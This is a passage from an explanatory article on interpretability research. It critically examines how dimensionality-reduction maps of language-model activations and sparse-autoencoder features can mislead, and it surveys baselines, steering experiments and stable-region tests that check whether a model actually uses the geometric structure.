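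During training, some of these spaces break away from the body and later rejoin it. The gap remained when the researchers raised the number of neighbours (k) from 45 to 125, but 125 is only about 0.05% of the points. They trained three more models from different starting weights. All three had a fin, but only one showed a similar break. The evidence for the break is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the fin.

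The researchers also varied k from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed anything that did not appear in every plot. This rule is demanding, but the paper mentions only the increase to 125 when it discusses the detached fin.

The paper argues that its findings aren't illusions because it focuses on large-scale patterns of nearness. This argument supports claims about which types of token lie together, but it is weaker support for claims about gaps, sizes and bends. The paper doesn't report neighbour recall, so it doesn't show how many neighbours the layout preserved. Focusing on large-scale patterns also doesn't by itself rule out artefacts, since UMAP is often least reliable about the overall arrangement.

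The argument is stronger here than it would be for most activations. Each point has only 16 coordinates, and two principal components account for about 98% of the variance, so PCA can confirm much of the layout directly.

The streak of numbers is easiest to see from one side, so it helps to view a 3D layout from several angles. But the paper does not compare the layout with a 2D UMAP of the same data, so the streak is not evidence that the third dimension was necessary.

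### Anthropic's first feature map

Some of the best-known UMAPs of language models show SAE features rather than activations. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) trained SAEs of different sizes on the 512 neurons of a one-layer model. One 2D map combined features from the SAEs with 512 and 4,096 features, and another added those from an SAE with 16,384. Both maps used k = 15 and cosine distance.

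The maps showed tight clusters of related features, such as those for Arabic script or base64, a way of writing data as text. Bricken and colleagues concluded that similar features have small angles between their vectors.

The map alone can't establish this, because every vector has nearest neighbours, even if the angles to them are large. If 4,096 features pointed in random directions in 512 dimensions, a typical feature would have a cosine similarity of about 0.16 to its closest neighbour. Similarities well above 0.16 would support the conclusion without any map.

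Combining several SAEs also makes clusters more likely. The smallest SAE had one base64 feature and the next had three, so base64 contributes four points to the first map. Because all of the SAEs learned from the same model, a cluster can partly consist of different versions of one feature.

Bricken and colleagues divided the first map into clusters by running HDBSCAN on a separate 10-dimensional UMAP. The clusters therefore aren't an independent check on the map, because UMAP could have torn the same regions in both projections. Tuononen and colleagues suspect this happened with their radio receiver.

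To test whether their features merely reflected patterns in the text, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and most of the others made little sense. These features were a good null dataset, because a UMAP of them would have shown how much of the clustering arises without a trained model. However, the researchers used the shuffled model only to assess their original features.

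### Isolated features in Llama

Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024) presents an interactive UMAP of features from a middle layer of the model. The map had clusters for subjects such as physics, programming and biomedical knowledge. Features for formatting tokens and for text repeated in every chat, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date, often appeared as isolated points or small groups far from the centre.

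The first of Goodfire's two possible explanations is that special tokens often have very long activation vectors, so their feature vectors may also be long, which would put them far from the others. This could explain the distance if the map used Euclidean distance and the feature vectors had different lengths. But many SAEs give every feature vector a length of one, and cosine distance ignores length. In either case, the extra length would appear in how strongly the features are active, not in where they lie on the map.

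The second explanation is that the model and the SAE memorised text that appeared very often in their training data. This is plausible for a repeated opening. Its tokens have identical activation vectors in every chat, so an SAE could learn a feature for each exact vector. Such a feature might have little in common with features that apply to many different texts.

The layout may also explain some of the small groups' isolation. If Goodfire used the default k of 15, a group of fewer than 15 features couldn't be a separate piece of the neighbour graph, because each feature would have at least one neighbour outside the group. UMAP would have had to place these linked features far apart. Comparing the isolated features' lengths and nearest-neighbour distances with those of other features would help distinguish these explanations.

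One of Goodfire's clusters contained features that made fine distinctions between types of behaviour. Goodfire notes that it had not verified that these features had distinct effects on the model.

### Choosing features before drawing the map

A map of every feature can be crowded as well as distorted. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues) proposes starting with a list of concepts instead. Its main list has 1,448 concepts in 53 categories, such as food and animals. For each concept, the software finds features in Gemma 2 2B whose written explanations have a similar meaning.

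The software then shows a UMAP of these features beside a ball mapper graph, a variant of Mapper in which each dot represents a ball of features in the full space, and the balls can overlap. In one example, two features about music albums were nearest neighbours in the full space. The UMAP distorted their closeness, while the graph kept them in the same dot. This example shows that UMAP can mislead someone looking at a particular feature, but not how often it does.

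In the middle layers, the UMAP showed two large clusters and the graph showed several smaller ones, which Yan and colleagues interpret as specialisation that UMAP missed. But the graph also depends on its settings. By default, the software shrinks the balls until none contains more than five features. Smaller balls share fewer features, so this limit could break a large cluster into pieces.

The approach also depends on the features' explanations. Searching for "fox" returned features about Fox News at successive layers, and features with vague or wrong explanations may not appear. The smaller map is easier to read, but it can't show how the whole dictionary is organised.

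### Do rich maps show more than superposition?

The feature maps place related features together, which has also inspired an argument that features' positions contain information the superposition hypothesis doesn't explain. According to this argument, if features overlapped only because a model has more of them than dimensions, their exact positions would be arbitrary and a UMAP of them should look random. The circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found is further evidence, because the days are in order as well as close together.

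The clusters' shapes are weak evidence of real structure, since UMAP can also produce clumps from noise. It is better evidence if features with related meanings are neighbours far more often than chance would predict, because their positions are then not arbitrary.

*HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* looked for such groups by clustering the feature vectors without first applying UMAP. One cluster in GPT-2 Small contained 17 features, all for compass directions. Another had features for the days of the week and one for "yesterday". A 2D PCA showed a curved arrangement like the one Engels and colleagues found.

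But HDBSCAN classified over 90% of the features at every layer of Gemma 2 2B as noise. In GPT-2 Small, it clustered about 35% at the best layer. The post's UMAPs show only the clustered features. Removing the rest is bound to make the clusters look more separate, because any features that lay between them are gone.

This doesn't refute the argument, because a few groups such as the compass directions are enough to show that positions aren't entirely random. The features labelled "noise" may also have structure, since density-based clustering often misses real groups in high dimensions. But the results don't support the impression a colourful map can give that most of a model's features belong to clear groups.

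Some of the clusters may also come from the SAE splitting one feature into several similar ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that these features also have similar effects on the model's output, and that superposition is more structured in real models than in their earlier toy models. If so, the maps are evidence against a theory in which feature positions are arbitrary, but not against superposition itself.

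### Testing the feature cloud directly

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) tested the arrangement of Gemma 2 2B's SAE features in the full space. Their pictures used PCA and t-SNE rather than UMAP.

They first compared the features with an isotropic Gaussian, which has equal variance in every direction, and found that the features did not fit it. At layer 12, the variance along successive principal components fell roughly as a power law with an exponent of −0.47, so the first component had almost nine times the variance of the hundredth. At layers 0 and 24, the exponent was about −0.25 and the ratio was only about three.

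This rules out a perfectly round cloud, but an elongated cloud without clusters would fail the same test. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the features' entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, with that of a Gaussian with the same covariance. A Gaussian has the highest entropy possible for its covariance, so a lower value indicates some further structure, such as clusters.

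The paper reports strong clustering, especially in the middle layers, but the result is hard to rely on. It defines "clustering entropy" as the entropy of a Gaussian minus that of the features, so a higher value means more structure. Yet it also describes this value as reduced in the middle layers, which would mean less structure there. The printed formula for the Gaussian's entropy lacks a factor of one half. The paper also uses different methods for the two entropies, estimating the features' entropy from nearest-neighbour distances in 100 dimensions but calculating the Gaussian's from a formula. Applying the estimator to random Gaussian samples as well would show how much of the difference comes from the estimator.

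Li and colleagues also looked for parallelograms, in which the step from "man" to "woman" matches the step from "king" to "queen". Their first search among SAE features found mostly noise. In the model's layer 0 activations, the main difference between paired words was their length. Linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate labelled groups, reduced the effect of word length and gave tighter clusters. Because this method uses the labels, testing it on new word pairs would strengthen the evidence.

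Their most convincing test looked at larger groups of features. They recorded which features were active in the same 256-token blocks across 50,000 documents, then grouped the features using only this information. When they made two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. The groups occupied different regions of a t-SNE plot.

Li and colleagues then checked this in the full space in two ways. First, they grouped the features again by cosine similarity and measured how well the two sets of groups agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels. Second, they trained a classifier to predict a feature's group from its vector. Its accuracy on features it had not seen was 74 standard deviations above that for random vectors.

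These figures rule out chance as an explanation for the match, but they don't measure how close it is. Li and colleagues grouped the features without using their positions, so the result is much better evidence of spatial organisation than colouring clusters on a map and finding a plausible name for each.

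## Whether the model uses the structure

Even a shape that exists in the full activation space may not affect what the model does next, because the shape can come from the text or the choice of prompts.

### Where a shape can come from

The simplest source of separation between clusters is the token itself, because the residual stream carries its embedding (its starting vector) forward. If all the legal prompts in a dataset end in a question mark and all the medical ones in a full stop, a plot of last-token activations may show two clusters that match the subjects perfectly, even though the punctuation caused them.

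The choice of prompts can also change the shape that activations form. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, assigned an arbitrary word to each square of a 5×5 grid and gave a language model long lists of the words visited by a random walk on the grid. The average activations for the 25 words formed a sheet, with neighbouring squares close together. The grid is flat, but the sheet bulged like part of a sphere. They attribute this to the walk, which visits inner squares more often. If each step goes to a random neighbour, the walk spends 5% of its time on each inner square and 2.5% on each corner. A faithful 3D plot would show the bulge, even though it reflects how often the model saw each word.

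The same researchers trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. The car moves along a line, but the activations formed a closed loop. The frames at the two ends of the valley are visually distinctive, and the network gave them similar activations. Someone who saw only the loop might wrongly conclude that the car was on a circular track.

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) give a less certain case in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. In several models, the steps from days to weeks, weeks to months and months to years were about equally long, as on a logarithmic scale. But the time spans in the prompts were also spaced logarithmically, so Tiblias and colleagues leave open whether the pattern comes from the models or the dataset.

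### Features of the activations and features of the model

Because of this problem, Apollo Research distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. It argues that one layer's activations partly reflect the statistics of the text, so a description that fits them in isolation may not match the model's computations.

Suppose each activation is the sum of a subject vector (legal or medical) and a language vector (English or French), so the activations form four clusters. Four features, such as "French legal text", describe these clusters exactly, and so do two independent variables, subject and language. The two-variable description matches the model if some later components respond only to the subject and others only to the language. If each later component responds to one particular combination instead, the four-feature description is the right one. The activations are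 the same in both cases, so analysing them more carefully can't show which description matches the model.

In the post's comments, one reader objected that a researcher could in principle notice that a space splits into independent parts without looking at later layers. Apollo Research agreed, but replied that the model may not process the parts separately even if the activations can be split that way. Another commenter thought that some of the post's examples involved the right underlying features, but grouped differently from how the model groups them. If so, the islands in a plot would still reflect features the model uses, though perhaps not as separate units.

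The paper acknowledges that its argument is not conclusive, which is why its title says only that this kind of interpretability "may" be doomed. The argument is a good reason to examine later layers, but it doesn't show how often the structure in activations goes unused. It is also weaker when a shape takes a lot of computation to build, because training is unlikely to produce that computation if the model doesn't use the result.

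### Making the same plot from other vectors

Baselines can show where a shape came from. The easiest one replaces each activation with its token's embedding. If the shape also appears in a projection of the embeddings, the layers didn't create it.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found such a shape in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They averaged the embeddings of all tokens with the same number of characters, from 1 to 14. In a PCA plot, the averages formed a circle with a ripple, and the first three components accounted for 70% of the variance. This circle is in the embeddings, so it exists before the model processes any text. By contrast, the number of characters since the last line break depends on all the tokens in between, so no token's embedding can contain it, and the model has to compute any curve ordered by that count.

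A second baseline uses an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Such a network can still preserve a lot of structure. Apart from a uniform change of scale, multiplying two vectors by a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix typically changes the distance between them by only about 1%, so most near neighbours remain near neighbours.

Texts can form islands by subject even in an untrained network. If the network's attention is spread evenly over the earlier tokens, its output is roughly an average of their vectors, so it reflects which words the text contains. Suppose each text contains 100 different words, and each word has a random vector of length one in 4,096 dimensions. If two legal texts share 40 words, their averages have a cosine similarity of about 0.40. If a legal and a medical text share 20, the similarity is about 0.20. Chance similarities between different words'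 vectors change these figures by only about 0.016. A neighbour graph would therefore mostly link legal texts to other legal texts, even though the network has learned nothing about law.

The researcher can also keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the layers. Comparing this version with the fully trained model shows what the trained layers add, whereas using a fully random network also removes what the embeddings learned.

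The third baseline matches the wording of the prompts except for the ending. Tiblias and colleagues wrote prompts that give dates for three people and end with an unfinished sentence, such as "The oldest is" or "The only one born in summer is". They compared activations at the final token, which is the same in both cases. The activations for different dates best fitted a circle with the first ending and separate clusters with the second. The dated sentences are also the same, so the change must depend on the ending. But they used the dates or categories to choose each projection, so finding clusters in one projection doesn't rule out a circle in other directions.

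A model can use a shape even if it also appears in a baseline. For example, every model uses token identity, which a random network also preserves. Intervening on the activations gives more direct evidence of use.

### Counting characters in a line

Some of the most detailed evidence of this kind comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters on the current line, compare it with the line width, and determine whether the next word will fit. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places.

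The researchers discovered the shape of the character count by studying learned features rather than from a plot of activations. They first tried probes and interventions, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. An attribution graph, which shows how learned features influence one another on a particular prompt, gave them a better starting point. The features came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE. One was active when the line had about 35 to 55 characters, and another at about 45 to 65. A wider search found ten such features with overlapping ranges, which suggested that they covered a continuous curve.

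The researchers then averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components explained 95% of the variance. In the first three, the averages formed a curve resembling a helix. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so someone relying on the probe might have assumed the counts lay along a straight line.

The twist alone would be weak evidence, as with the waves in GPT-2's position vectors. To test whether the model used the subspace containing the curve, the researchers set that part of the activations to zero at an early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. They used random subspaces of the same size for comparison.

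They also changed the count directly. In one prompt with a width of 50, the last line had 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". With its space and full stop, this needs ten characters, so it doesn't fit. The researchers replaced the average activation for the original count with the average for another count c:

new activation = old activation − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

They did this at three neighbouring early layers for the last two tokens, setting the count for the earlier token six characters lower. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the averages changed whether the model predicted a line break.

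Both experiments show that the model reads the count from this subspace, but they could have given the same results if the count lay along a straight line. Evidence that the curve itself matters comes from attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. Some heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up, at a small offset, with a similar curve for line width, and the match is strongest when the line is almost full. If each quantity lay along a single line, a linear operation could only stretch or shift it, not make the match peak at a chosen difference. The output of one such head doesn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but the combined output of several heads with different offsets does.

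Gurnee and colleagues also tested the mechanism without editing any activations. Some of the heads involved in counting attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in lists of code changes. Inserting this string in the prompt, without changing the line's length, drew the heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried, most had a moderate effect and a few, mainly related to code, had a large one. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more. The model computed all the activations itself, so the result can't come from an artificial state created by an edit.

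### Adding noise to a small subspace

Tiblias and colleagues used a simpler test on more models and types of data. Their method, supervised multidimensional scaling, starts with a proposed shape and finds the linear projection that fits it best. For dates on a circle, with the year scaled to run from 0 to 1, the target distance between two dates is

2·sin(π·min(δ, 1 − δ)),

where δ is the difference between them. The method then measures how closely the projected distances match the targets on data that it did not use to find the projection. They repeated this for seven candidate shapes. As a control, they fitted durations to a line with real and with shuffled labels. In Llama 3.2 3B, the score was 2.17 with the real labels and 0.47 with the shuffled ones, where higher is better.

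The researchers tested whether a model used such a subspace by adding random noise to it at the first layer, at the last token of the date or time. They ran the test on three tasks with Llama 3.2 3B, which had answered about 81% of the date questions correctly. Noise in a two-dimensional subspace of the model's 3,072-dimensional activation space reduced accuracy, and more noise reduced it further. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

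The random subspaces are a weak control. A random two-dimensional subspace contains on average only 0.07% of any given vector's squared length, so noise added there barely affects the directions that encode the date. A subspace that encodes something irrelevant to the question, such as what the people did on those dates, would have been a stronger control.

The noise test shows that the model uses the subspace, but not that it uses the circle. Noise destroys information however the model arranges it, so it could harm accuracy just as much if the dates lay along a line.

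Tiblias and colleagues also found that better-fitting shapes went with higher accuracy, with a Spearman correlation of 0.51 across tasks in three Llama models. Differences between tasks could explain most of this correlation. Questions about categories, such as seasons, had fit scores above 6 and generally higher accuracy than the other tasks, which had fit scores below 4. Within the date task, the 3B and 8B models had nearly identical fit scores of 2.50 and 2.48, but answered 81% and 39% of the questions correctly.

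*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that even a successful intervention can be misleading. Suppose that legal prompts have the value +1 along a direction u and medical prompts have −1, but later layers ignore u and respond to another direction v, along which real text always has the value 0. A researcher takes a legal activation and replaces its component along the diagonal between u and v with that of a medical activation. This changes its (u, v) values from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and the output changes because the value along v is no longer 0. The researcher might conclude that the model uses the diagonal to distinguish legal from medical prompts, although it never does this on real text.

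Removing the diagonal component would also change v, so an ablation could produce the same illusion. Tracing which parts of the model write to the subspace can expose this illusion, because nothing normally writes to v. Gurnee and colleagues' account of character counting is stronger because they identified attention heads that build the curve as well as heads that read it.

### Steering along a curve

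Steering means changing a model's activations to change its output in a chosen way. Most steering methods add a fixed vector, which moves the activation along a straight line. If real activations lie on a curve, a straight line between two points on the curve leaves it in between. Steering along each path and comparing the outputs tests whether the curve matters.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched the distribution. The activations for means from 300 to 700, all with a standard deviation of 100, formed a curve. The researchers then tried to shift the model's predicted mean from 300 to 500. Moving the activations in a straight line towards those for 700 shifted the mean but made the predicted distribution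 much wider. Moving them along the curve kept the standard deviation closer to 100.

The straight path could have worked. The logarithm of a normal distribution is a parabola, and averaging two parabolas of the same width gives another of that width, centred halfway between them. If the model's scores for the numbers had been exact parabolas that depended linearly on its activations, the midpoint would have given a normal distribution around 500 with the right width. The failure therefore reflects how this model approximates the distribution. One possible reason is that training does little to make the model precise about numbers far from the mean, because they are very unlikely.

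Sarfati and colleagues steered the model this way at its last layer, where only rescaling and conversion into probabilities remain. The experiment shows that the curve matters for those steps, but can't show whether earlier layers use it. The researchers also limit their conclusions to numerical settings.

Wurgaft and colleagues compared straight and curved paths for steering Llama 3.1 8B between pairs of answers to questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's normal output probabilities, then measured how far the outputs strayed from it during steering.

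They also worked backwards. They started from a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, then measured how closely those activations followed the activation curve. In the table, lower distances and higher R² values are better:

| Task | Output distance, curved path | Output distance, straight path | R² of activations found by search | R² of straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
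| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On the curved path, probability moved through the answers in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight path, it often jumped between answers that aren't next to each other.

The curved path has an advantage partly because it passes close to averages of activations that the model produced on real questions, so natural outputs near those points are unsurprising. The backward search is more informative because it started from the outputs, although the match for ages was fairly weak. Layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, so the curve may mostly represent the answer that the model is about to give. Engels and colleagues' earlier interventions on day-of-week circles are better evidence that a model uses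 such a shape to work out the answer, because they changed the model's representation of the day in the question at early layers.

The distances between concepts can also predict the side effects of steering. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering a model's interpretation of a story towards sadness often made anger seem more likely too, and that related concepts changed together. This is evidence that closeness affects the model's behaviour. The effect doesn't require a curve, though, because adding a vector along one direction also affects any other direction at a small angle to it.

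### Islands that the output defines

A researcher can also look for islands without a layout. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) defines a stable region as a part of activation space where small changes barely affect the output. At the boundary between two regions, a small change has a large effect.

To find these boundaries, they took the last-token activations A and B from two prompts after the first layer. They moved from A to B in 50 steps, inserted each intermediate vector into the model's run on the first prompt, and measured

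d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖,

where α runs from 0 to 1 and F gives the last layer's activation for the inserted vector. If the output changes at a steady rate, d(α) is a straight line. If A and B are in different stable regions, it stays nearly flat, jumps, and becomes flat again.

The second pattern appeared for prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very". For more similar prompts, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was nearly linear. These examples are too few to establish that the regions correspond to meaning, particularly since the prompts in each pair differ only in their last token.

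The researchers also tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training. In randomly initialised models, the output changed almost linearly, so the models acquire the jumps in training. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

*Activation plateaus*, a follow-up from October 2025, examines where in a model these flat stretches and sudden changes arise. It suggests that they could help researchers find a model's features, if they turn out to be closely related to those features. *Activation Plateaus*, a separate paper, describes a comparison in which the flat areas were more pronounced around real activations than around synthetic ones. A flat stretch near A may therefore partly reflect the model's tolerance of small errors around any real activation,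 and doesn't necessarily mean that A belongs to a large region.

### Testing a UMAP island by its effect on the output

Suppose a 3D UMAP shows legal and medical texts as two islands. To test whether this division affects the model's output, a researcher can select 500 pairs of texts with one from each island, and 500 pairs with both from the same island. All the texts should end in the same token, and the distances between paired activations should be similar in both sets. Otherwise, pairs from different islands might show larger changes in output because their activations are further apart or their texts end in different words.

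The researcher then moves between each pair in the full activation space, at the same layer as the plot, and records the model's output probabilities. The size and sharpness of the change both matter. One measure of sharpness is the largest share of the total change that occurs within any tenth of the path. A steady change gives 0.1, and a sudden jump gives close to 1.

If most pairs from different islands show a large, sharp change and pairs within an island show little change, the islands behave like stable regions. If both sets show large jumps, each island contains many regions, and the division between legal and medical texts is just one of many. If the change is gradual in both sets, the gap in the plot doesn't correspond to a sharp boundary in the output. The pairs within an island are needed for comparison because Janiak and colleagues found jumps between unrelated prompts in general.

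The output can jump along a straight path even when the regions are connected. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, straight paths between weekdays produced jumps, while the curved path moved through the days in order. The researcher should therefore also try paths through real activations, such as those for malpractice cases, to see whether the output changes gradually along them.

The next token may also be a poor measure of what the model does with a subject. A legal and a medical text that both end in "according to" might both continue with "the", even if the model has stored different information about their subjects, and that difference may only affect the output several words later. The researcher can allow for this by comparing longer continuations after each edit. The model can also recover the subject from the rest of the prompt at later tokens, so the edit may have to cover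 several token positions to have any effect.
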